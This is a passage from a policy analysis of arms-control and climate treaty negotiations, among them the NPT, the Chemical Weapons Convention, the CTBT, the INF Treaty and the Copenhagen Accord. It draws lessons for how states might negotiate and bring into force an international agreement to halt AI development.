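The states with the most to give up were slow to join. The treaty did not need ratification by West Germany, Italy or Japan to enter into force in 1970, and they joined in 1975 and 1976. France and China joined in 1992, and they had to give up little because the treaty recognised them as nuclear powers.

| State | What it did |
|---|---|
| France, China | Joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear powers |
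| Argentina, Chile | Joined in 1995 |
| Brazil | Joined in 1998 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | Never joined |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006 |

The National Security Archive's documents describe what American officials saw as a chain reaction among holdouts, in which Pakistan would not join without India, and Argentina and Chile would not join without Brazil. The treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon status made India's position harder to resolve. India could join only if it gave up its weapons or the members amended the treaty, which would need the approval of all five nuclear powers and a majority of all parties. Instead, the United States negotiated an exception, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, allowed civilian nuclear trade with India. India thus received one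 of the main benefits of membership without joining, which was awkward for states that had given up the bomb to get it.

North Korea exposed another weakness, which is that Article X lets members withdraw at three months' notice, a provision copied from the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the ability to produce weapons material, and then leave and build a bomb. A standby agreement on AI would be particularly vulnerable to this. Its members could go on buying chips and training researchers until activation, and a state that left just before a halt would start with everything it had accumulated.

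Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why some states joined quickly and others did not. His model treats the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. A state will join and comply, if cheating is not an attractive option, when

$$a + d \geq z - c$$

Here *a* is the reward for joining, *d* is the sanction for staying out, *z* is the influence a bomb would give the state over a rival, and *c* is the cost of building the bomb. A uniform offer good enough to persuade the state with the most dangerous rival would be far too generous to everyone else. The cheapest strategy for the nuclear powers is therefore to offer a general treaty with modest rewards, make separate deals with states that need more, and punish the few that would cost too much to win over.

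Verdier finds this pattern in the membership data. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the treaty's terms alone. NATO members also had American protection. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off reactor fuel and equipment but promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out regardless.

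If Verdier is right, who drafts an AI halt text matters less for the difficult states than the separate offers they receive. Even a text that all states had negotiated might need side deals with countries such as France, which has its own AI developer, or the Netherlands, which would lose exports of chipmaking machines. Preparing those deals would take time on any route.

### Collusion between the superpowers

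In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the two usual scholarly descriptions of the NPT are both incomplete. One is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which the non-nuclear states agreed to forgo the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. The other is that it was a cartel the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else.

They argue that most states would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world where everybody has them. These states comply voluntarily as long as they expect their rivals to comply too. A few others want the bomb regardless, and somebody has to stop them. That takes a lot of resources, and a superpower acting alone would risk pushing the state it pressured towards the other superpower. Both superpowers therefore have to enforce the rules together. They can do this only if there are few states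 to coerce, so they also need the bargain that keeps most states content.

Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of certain other states. They also explain the timing. Until well into the 1960s, both governments saw advantages in helping some allies get nuclear weapons. Then France became more troublesome within NATO and China broke with Moscow, and the superpowers learned that a nuclear ally is hard to control.

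Coe and Vaynman support this with records of the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. According to the reviews in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and other scholars, 2017), the evidence shows that the two governments pressured reluctant states and responded together to suspicious nuclear activity. Neither offered support or reassurance to states that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

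Sarah Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, describes how in August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The two governments shared intelligence and pressed South Africa until it called off the test, though its weapons programme continued. At the time, the Soviet press was accusing the West of helping South Africa to get the bomb. American and Soviet officials went on to hold high-level consultations on proliferation about every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

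The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, doubts that difficult allies explain the superpowers' change of policy. He thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany, and that both powers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He also points to cases where they did not enforce the rules. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974, because West Germany was by then safely committed and a nuclear India might help balance China. Washington came to tolerate Israeli and Pakistani weapons for similar reasons.

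In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland raise a different difficulty. They argue that the rivalry between two superpowers gave holdouts room to escape pressure, and that American policy against proliferation became much stronger after the Cold War ended. France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty in the 1990s, which fits this argument well. But some of them also had their own reasons, such as the end of apartheid and of the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil.

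The collusion argument is therefore more convincing about what worked than about how often the superpowers colluded. They cooperated when it suited both, and made exceptions for friendly states that were useful to them. For an AI halt, the argument suggests that Washington and Beijing need to agree on enforcement, whether the text starts in bilateral or multilateral talks. If they disagreed, a holdout could buy chips from one of them while the other tried to cut it off. A treaty would still help them in a way that a private understanding between two powers would not. *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (CSSS/JMCNS, 2019) points out that a state that disregards its own binding commitment gives others a solid basis for coercion.

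### The unfinished promise of Article VI

Non-nuclear members say that they have kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers have not. The International Court of Justice supported their reading of Article VI in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding unanimously that the duty to negotiate disarmament includes concluding the negotiations. The nuclear powers reply that Article VI requires good-faith talks and sets no date, and that global stockpiles have fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s. Most of the cuts were American and Russian, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute, a US think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, notes that China and Russia have expanded their nuclear programmes and that the United States has approved a modernisation plan costing nearly $2 trillion.

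Frustration over this led a large group of states to write a treaty of their own. The General Assembly authorised talks in December 2016, and delegates negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in New York between March and July 2017. It bans possession for all its members, so none has a lesser status. In *Africa’s disarmament experience holds lessons for a stalled nuclear debate*, Robin Möser describes African states as long-standing advocates of disarmament who resented the slow progress and their exclusion from global forums.

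On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. It entered into force in January 2021 after 50 ratifications, and by late 2025 it had more than 70 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks, and none has joined. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

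Negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons lasted less than four months from opening to vote, less than half the time between the joint NPT draft and the NPT's signature. Multilateral negotiations can therefore be very fast when the states that would have to change their behaviour stay away and the others can vote instead of seeking consensus. The treaty has legitimacy among its supporters, but it has not removed any warheads. A halt treaty written by UN members without the United States and China could easily end up the same way.

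The NPT's last three review conferences have also ended without an agreed document, most recently on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said a very important reason was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards. Viet decided not to put the text forward, and called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry disagreed, saying that the lack of a document was no tragedy (RIA Novosti, 2026).

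The disarmament promise does not explain all three failures. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a dispute that grew out of the resolution adopted to secure the treaty's extension in 1995. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes from this record that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not concentrate on them. Still, Verdier notes that the unkept promise of disarmament had been a sticking point at every review conference up to 2008. Khotcholava (2026), of the UN's disarmament research institute, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months after the conference in New York.

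The treaty's main duties do not depend on these conferences, so members remain bound even when they cannot agree on a document. But if the parties to a standby agreement had to activate the halt by consensus at such a conference, a dispute over Iran or Ukraine could prevent them from stopping AI development in time.

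## Two universal negotiations: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy the ones they have. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including the underground tests that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed. Diplomats negotiated both in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which takes decisions by consensus. The convention has been in force since 1997, and almost every state is a member. The CTBT has 179 ratifications but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and some have not.

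The Geneva conference had about 40 members until June 1996 and 61 after that, so it was not strictly universal, although it invited non-members to take part in the test-ban talks. Because the nuclear powers, their allies and the leading non-aligned states all negotiated there, these two treaties are still the best available tests of the multilateral-first route.

### Chemical weapons and the two superpowers

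Chemical weapons had been on the agenda in Geneva since August 1968, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). At first the United States and the Soviet Union tried to lead, as they had with the NPT. In 1974 they agreed to develop a joint proposal in bilateral talks and submit it to the other states. They never produced a joint draft treaty, but their working group discussed several ideas that the convention later used. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's national authority for the convention, lists controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, a permanent secretariat, routine inspections, and "challenge" inspections, which a member demands when it suspects another of cheating.

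Formal multilateral work began in March 1980, when the conference set up a working group. In April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a complete draft treaty. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed it, but it became the basis of the "rolling text", a draft that delegations revised as they reached agreement. Inspections remained difficult to negotiate until August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

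The two superpowers, which had by far the largest stocks, then made two bilateral agreements. According to the Russian think tank PIR Center, they signed a memorandum in Wyoming on 23 September 1989 on exchanging data about chemical weapons and experimenting with verification. Each government could check the other's figures before it had to destroy anything. On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord on destroying the weapons. According to FAS's *CWC Timeline*, both countries would stop production when the accord entered into force, begin destroying most of their declared stocks by the end of 1992, and cut them to 5,000 tons by 2002, with on-site inspections.

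The 1990 accord's full title included "measures to facilitate" the multilateral convention, and the conference adopted the convention 27 months later, after more than a decade of work. That timing suggests the superpowers had removed a large obstacle. However, the Cold War was ending in the same years, which would have made both agreements easier to reach. The accord never entered into force, so it contributed mostly by showing the other delegations that the two main possessors were willing to disarm and admit inspectors.

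Other states shaped the final text. In March 1992 Australia offered a compromise draft that differed from American positions on several important issues. In June the German chairman, Adolph Ritter von Wagner, issued a complete text with his own solutions to the remaining disputes, and the conference adopted a revised version on 3 September. The convention was also fairer than the superpowers' accord, because it requires every member to give up all its chemical weapons, while the accord would have let each superpower keep 5,000 tons.

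The United States and China could divide the work on an AI halt in a similar way. They could exchange data on their chips and try out inspections of each other's data centres while a larger group negotiated the treaty. The two countries would then work directly on the problems that only they can solve, and other states would still help write the rules. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took 12 years to negotiate, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), and that would be far too slow for AI.

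### A threshold of any 65 states

The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. It would enter into force 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, regardless of which states they were.

The convention took effect on 29 April 1997, so the 65th ratification must have arrived at the end of October 1996. The United States and Russia, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, had not yet ratified, so the convention was going to start without them. That prospect helped to bring the United States in. Johnson explains that the Clinton administration told the Senate the country would miss out on important posts and decisions if the convention began without it. The United States ratified on 25 April, four days before the convention took effect, and Russia followed in November.

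NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* listed 194 members in April 2026. Israel had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not ratified it, and three states, including Egypt and North Korea, had done neither.

A low threshold might not put the same pressure on a government to join an AI agreement. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining the convention required it to give up relatively little. A seat on a governing council would be a weak reason for a government to halt an industry it regarded as vital.

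### The test ban: 32 months of talks

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations on a complete test ban, and they began in Geneva in January 1994. The first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, hoped to finish before the NPT extension conference of April 1995. The Acronym Institute (1996), a British disarmament group that followed the talks, reported that the nuclear powers prevented this. China wanted to keep testing, and France wanted the option to test until it had elected a new president. A negotiation among the five nuclear powers alone would have had the same problem, because it would have included both countries.

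The NPT conference then gave the talks a deadline. Graham (2009), a senior American arms control official at the time, recalls in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the main political concession made in return for extending the NPT indefinitely was a promise to complete the test ban by the end of 1996. In January 1996, the rolling text still had 1,200 brackets around disputed wording, by the Acronym Institute's count.

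A new chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, set the rolling text aside and presented his own draft on 28 May. Johnson writes that from then on, negotiations among all the members no longer played a relevant role. Ramaker consulted delegations separately and called together 16 key states for the hardest issues. On 28 June he issued a revised draft and said the negotiations were over.

He reopened the text once, in August, after the United States and China made a deal on inspections. The change required at least 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member executive council to approve an inspection. India was furious, because nobody had been willing to reopen the draft for its proposals, and parts of the Indian press concluded that only recognised nuclear powers got a hearing. A multilateral negotiation can therefore lose legitimacy, much as a bilateral one can, if the great powers settle the last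 questions between themselves.

### How India used the consensus rule

India still wanted to keep its nuclear option open. Its delegation demanded that all parties commit to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, which the nuclear powers were never going to accept. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India could not join the treaty in its existing form. She also rejected any wording that limited India's freedom to stay out.

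The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) records how isolated India was. Forty states, including all five recognised nuclear powers and Israel, were ready to support the draft treaty, although none was fully satisfied with it. India would not let the committee send the text to the full conference. Then, with Iran's support, it stopped the conference from sending the General Assembly even a report without the text.

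Governments accept a consensus rule because it protects them from being outvoted on their own security. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a large group can sometimes reach consensus, but many negotiations have had to leave Geneva. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* describes a conference there that often cannot agree on its agenda, and notes that supporters of the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons had to negotiate them elsewhere. The UN talks on autonomous weapons also work by consensus.

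Supporters of the test ban got around India's opposition. On 22 August, in the middle of a speech thanking his colleagues, the Belgian ambassador asked the conference to issue the treaty text as an official document. The president recorded this as a decision before anyone could object. Australia then took the document to New York and attached it to a resolution with 127 co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

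The block in Geneva therefore delayed adoption of the text by only about three weeks. Getting around the block worked because nearly all the states that a test ban needed were in favour. The same manoeuvre would achieve little for an AI halt if the United States or China objected.

### Forty-four vetoes

The condition for entry into force did much more damage. Under Article XIV, the CTBT takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on an annexed list have ratified it. Those states were members of the Geneva conference in June 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can keep the treaty out of force for everyone by not ratifying it.

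Early in the talks, most delegations wanted a simpler rule. Japan suggested 30 ratifications and Australia 60, while Sweden proposed 40, including the five nuclear powers. China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty must also wait for India, Israel and Pakistan. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a number alone could not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

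Britain suggested a formula that would in effect have covered only those eight states. Egypt and other Arab states objected because they did not want to do anything that might legitimise Israel's nuclear status, and India and Israel complained that the formula singled them out. Graham explains that Ramaker chose the longer list to avoid singling out India, Pakistan and Israel. The negotiators had therefore given 36 more states a veto, largely to disguise whom the condition was for.

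Several delegations proposed an escape clause. The United States suggested that if the treaty was not in force after two years, and all five nuclear powers had ratified, the ratifying states could meet and waive the remaining conditions. On 20 June Ramaker proposed that 75 ratifications would be enough after five years, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference. The conference could then bring the treaty into effect by a two-thirds vote. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected this proposal. The final text provides only for conferences that discuss how to speed up ratification and cannot change the condition for entry into force.

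Mexico called the article the treaty's most serious shortcoming. India warned that the states most eager for early entry into force had made sure it would never happen. It also objected that no earlier treaty had depended on a state that had already refused its terms. The objection was fair, since the negotiators had made entry into force depend on India after it told them it would not sign.

It is less clear that they had to. According to Graham, China made very clear that it would not legally commit to stop testing unless India did the same. Johnson is more doubtful, because the Chinese ambassador called some other issues essential to a deal but never said this of India's membership. She also reports that a former American official remembered a message from Moscow that summer. It proposed that if the Geneva talks had not finished by September, the five nuclear powers should conclude the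 treaty among themselves and open it to others, as three powers had done in 1963. Washington wanted a multilateral treaty and did not take up the idea.

If the message was real, Russia would have settled for a less demanding condition, but Ramaker did not know this. He feared that the talks would start over if any of the five nuclear powers rejected his first draft, so he gave the most stubborn delegations what they asked for. The consensus rule also did indirect harm, because a chairman who needs everyone's agreement has to take seriously every threat to walk out.

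The smaller treaty that Moscow reportedly suggested would probably not have entered into force either. Requiring ratification by only the five nuclear powers would still have blocked the CTBT, because two of them, the United States and China, have not ratified it.

### The missing states in 2026

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The most recent was Tonga, which signed and ratified on 7 July. Ratifications from nine of the 44 listed states were still missing.

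| Listed states | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| India, North Korea, Pakistan | Have not signed |
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | Signed but have not ratified |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in November 2023 |

Egypt, Iran and North Korea are among the test ban treaty's nine holdouts only because the treaty adopted the longer list of required states. The other six are among the eight states that China, Russia and Britain had wanted to bind from the start. Of those eight, only Britain and France are now committed.

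The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Graham thought in 2009 that China, Israel and perhaps India were waiting for the United States to ratify. Pakistan had said in 1996 that its signature depended on the situation in its region, and diplomats took this to mean that it was waiting for India. When every listed state must ratify, each gains little by going first, because its ratification has no legal effect until the last state ratifies.

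A listed state can also reverse its ratification, as Russia did on 2 November 2023, during the war in Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin presented this as correcting an imbalance, since the United States had never ratified, and said that Russia would not test unless the United States did so first. At the end of 2008 the treaty had 148 ratifications and lacked those of nine listed states. It has since gained 31 ratifications but still lacks nine listed states, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia later revoked its ratification.

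In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and it has accused Russia of testing too. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny the accusations. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that the seismic data on the Lop Nur event are inconclusive. Inspectors might be able to settle the matter, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires the missing ratifications.

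A threshold of 65 ratifications would have brought the CTBT into force many years ago, but inspectors could still not have entered China's test site at Lop Nur unless China ratified. China might have felt more pressure to ratify if the treaty's organisation had already been working, as the United States did with the CWC in 1997, though the Senate's rejection of the CTBT in 1999 suggests that such pressure has limits.

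The CTBT has nevertheless achieved a good deal. The signatories set up a preparatory commission, which has more than 300 staff and runs a worldwide network of sensors that is about 90% complete. The network and staff together cost around $140 million a year. The network detected every North Korean test between 2006 and 2017. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but neither had signed.

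The CTBT is an encouraging precedent for a standby agreement on AI, because states could build much of the monitoring before the agreement bound anyone. They could register chips and train inspectors under a preparatory commission like the CTBT's. Access to another country's data centres would be harder to arrange without a treaty in force, just as on-site inspections have been for the CTBT.

### Who negotiates, who can block and who must ratify

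Negotiators can invite every state without requiring every state to agree on the text or to ratify it before it takes effect, because they choose each of these rules separately.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks to adoption | 12 years | 32 months |
| Adoption of the text | By consensus in Geneva | By vote in New York, after India blocked consensus |
| Entry condition | Ratification by any 65 states | Ratification by all 44 listed states |
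| Opening for signature to entry into force | 51 months | Not in force after 30 years |

A large negotiation takes time because more governments have demands to settle. But the CTBT talks were shorter than the 39 months three powers spent in Geneva from 1958 without producing a treaty. A deadline that everyone had endorsed probably helped more than a smaller group would have.

A consensus rule causes delay later, when the text is ready for adoption. States negotiating an AI halt could avoid this by agreeing at the outset that two-thirds of them can adopt the text. The United States and China might refuse to attend on those terms, even though they would remain free not to ratify.

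A universal entry condition is the hardest to get around because it takes effect after negotiations have ended. States that have ratified a treaty can agree to apply it provisionally among themselves, and Austria proposed a mechanism for this in 1995. The United States objected that provisional application would lack full legal force, so nobody could compel a suspected violator to admit inspectors.

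A standby agreement could combine the two treaties' approaches because, unlike either of them, it has a preparatory stage between entry into force and the halt itself. Ratification by any 40 or 50 states could bring the agreement into force and start the preparatory duties. The halt could wait until a few named states had ratified, such as the United States, China and the main chip suppliers. Since any named state could then delay the halt, though not the preparations, the list should include only states that the halt could not work without.

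## Two small-group texts that others would not accept: the INF Treaty and the Copenhagen Accord

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Twenty years later the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban, and none did. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement on climate change. The United States settled the last disputed points with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The next morning a UN conference failed to adopt the accord, although most of the countries present supported it. The states that ignored the INF invitation had military reasons, whereas much of the anger in Copenhagen was about how a few leaders had written the text.

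### The INF Treaty and the invitation of 2007

The treaty obliged the two powers to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to have them again. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, less than six months after signature, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017).

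The INF Treaty dealt mainly with a danger in Europe, where the missiles it banned could reach their targets within minutes. It had no accession clause, so other states had no ready way to join.

By 2007 Russia was bothered that China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all had missiles that the INF Treaty barred Russia from building. President Putin told the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty unless it covered other countries too, according to *dancing with missiles* (2007), a news story reposted on a blog. On 25 October the two governments issued the *Joint U.S.-Russian Statement* (U.S. State Department, 2007) at the UN, asking all interested countries to discuss "imparting a global character" to the ban by giving up the same missiles, as Oneindia (2007) reported. In February 2008 Russia's foreign minister presented an outline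 of a wider treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but no state with such missiles agreed to give them up.

Other countries had little reason to join the INF Treaty. The United States and Russia would have kept their long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, while China would have had to scrap most of its missile force. India and Pakistan relied on missiles of the range it banned against each other, and Iran used them to make up for a weak air force. The United States and Russia also offered nothing in return. In terms of Verdier's model of the NPT, the reward for joining and the sanction for staying out were both close to zero.

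If all these states had written the treaty together, China could have asked for limits on American sea- and air-launched missiles. The United States would probably have refused, so a multilateral negotiation might have ended with no ban. The bilateral route eliminated 2,692 missiles within four years.

### China's missiles and the American withdrawal of 2019

From 2014, the US State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range. Russia denied it. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, his government gave formal notice the following February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

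The official reason for the US withdrawal was Russian cheating, and NATO's other members accepted the American finding. But American commanders were also worried about China. Admiral Harry Harris, who led US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he said the United States would develop such missiles unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. The day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary said he wanted to place some in Asia. China openly opposed making the treaty multilateral.

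How much China mattered is hard to judge. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after first accusing Russia, which suggests that the violation alone was not enough to make it leave. But it spent those years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and in that time Russia began to deploy the missile. Most likely, Russia's cheating gave Washington legal grounds to leave, and China's missiles gave it less reason to save the treaty. If Russia had complied, the United States might well have stayed, at least for some years.

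An AI halt between two powers could face the same pressure much sooner. China took decades to build the missile force that worried Harris, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest AI developer to catch up with the two leaders in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore need an accession clause and incentives for others to join from the beginning.

### New START and the Shenzhen meeting

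The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It expired in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

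No warhead limit would suit all three countries, because their stockpiles are so unequal. A common ceiling near the American level would allow China to have about eight times as many warheads as it has now. A ceiling near the Chinese level would require the other two to scrap most of theirs. Limits in proportion to present stockpiles would keep China permanently in third place.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but did not solve this problem. Their statement, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. One promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits on arsenals and no date for talks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations.

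The other points concern UN reform, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court. The three leaders warned the court, which is seeking Putin's arrest, not to abuse its jurisdiction. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a British think tank, complained in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Other governments could easily react the same way if two of those leaders presented them with a finished text on AI.

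The United States and China are closer in AI than in warheads, since Chinese models trail American ones by months. A common limit on what models can do would therefore require similar sacrifices from both countries. But the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's figures for chips added since 2022, so Beijing could object to a freeze on chips for the same reason it resists limits on warheads.

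### How five governments settled the Copenhagen Accord

The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 was supposed to conclude two years of talks among all 194 parties to the UN's climate convention. Their main draft had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording, according to IISD's detailed record of the conference, *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009*.

Denmark, which presided over the conference, tried to speed up the talks with its own text. An early version leaked in the first week, and when the Danes announced on 16 December that they would introduce their texts, so many developing countries objected that the conference lost a day. The Danes also asked to negotiate in a small group. Rajamani (2010), in *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord*, explains that some developing states blocked the request because they wanted seats for political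 and ideological groupings rather than the usual regions and coalitions.

The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, convened a group anyway. By Rajamani's count it had 28 members, including all the major emitters and representatives of the poorest and most vulnerable countries. But it was also slow. Dialogue Earth's *the last minute deal* reports that after working through the night of 17 December, the group's officials had agreed on only two and a half of twelve paragraphs.

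The next evening China's premier, Wen Jiabao, was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa when President Obama walked in unannounced. Jairam Ramesh, then India's environment minister, described the meeting in The Hindu's *Hard Choices at Copenhagen*. Obama named three obstacles: a global goal for cutting emissions by 2050, international checks on each country's actions, and a commitment to a legally binding treaty. He quickly gave way on the goal and later on the treaty.

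They spent most of their time on the checks. The Americans wanted the word "review" or "assessment", which the other four would not accept. The five settled on "international consultations and analysis", with a promise to respect national sovereignty. China's chief climate negotiator was so angry at this compromise that he banged the table and shouted, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate.

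The accord aimed to keep global warming below 2°C. Rich countries would set their own emission targets, and developing countries would list the actions they planned. Rich countries also promised nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Bodansky (2010), in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, describes the accord as a political rather than a legal document.

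In one evening, five governments thus broke a deadlock that 28 had not broken overnight and 194 had not broken in two years. But as in Moscow in 1963, they were quick partly because they left out some of the hardest questions.

### Objections to procedure and to content

Obama announced the deal and flew home before most delegations had seen the text, and many delegates first read about it on the internet. At 3 am on 19 December Rasmussen opened the closing plenary, asked the conference to adopt the accord, and gave delegations an hour to read it. The parties had never agreed on a voting rule, so adoption required consensus. On the opening day Papua New Guinea had proposed allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the other parties could not agree on that.

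Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela led the opposition. IISD's record shows two kinds of complaint.

| Kind | Objection | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | One hour was not enough to decide on millions of lives | Bolivia, Cuba |
| Procedure | Leaders had announced a deal before the conference saw it | Tuvalu |
| Procedure | Only 25 of 192 countries had prepared it, without a mandate from the rest | Venezuela |
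| Procedure | It should count only as a proposal from the countries that wrote it | Nicaragua |
| Content | A limit of 2°C was too high | Bolivia, Sudan |
| Content | It did not guarantee the future of the Kyoto Protocol, the existing treaty on emission cuts | Tuvalu |
| Content | The money was a "bribe" | Sudan |

Many of the accord's supporters disliked its content too. Senegal regretted that it did not mention binding commitments, and the Maldives wanted warming limited to 1.5°C. They still asked the conference to adopt it, so weak content alone does not explain the opposition.

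The Maldives and Tuvalu are both low-lying island states that rising seas could make uninhabitable, but they took opposite positions on the accord. The Maldives had taken part in Rasmussen's group, and its delegate pleaded with other developing countries not to abandon the document. Tuvalu's delegate rejected it. Grenada, whose prime minister had also taken part, spoke for the alliance of small island states and called the process "sincere and legitimate". The African Group and the least developed countries, whose representatives had been in the room, also supported the accord.

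Taking part in the negotiations therefore seems to have affected whether countries accepted the accord, though other factors did too. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela belonged to a left-wing alliance hostile to the United States, and might have opposed anything Obama brokered. China had helped write the text, yet its delegate questioned the legal significance of joining something that a "very small group" had negotiated.

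Britain proposed adopting the accord and recording who objected, but Rasmussen replied that UN consensus rules did not allow it. After informal talks involving the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, the conference agreed on a decision that "takes note" of the accord. According to Bodansky, this gave the accord some standing in the UN process, but less than approval would have. States that supported the accord could ask the UN climate secretariat to list them.

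### From Copenhagen to Cancún

Most states did so. By Bodansky's count, more than 90 states, accounting for over 80% of global emissions, had submitted plans or expressions of support by 10 February 2010. The UNFCCC's *Information provided by Parties to the Convention relating to the Copenhagen Accord* lists a final total of 141. The list includes none of the six opponents. It also omits Saudi Arabia and Grenada, even though both had helped negotiate the text.

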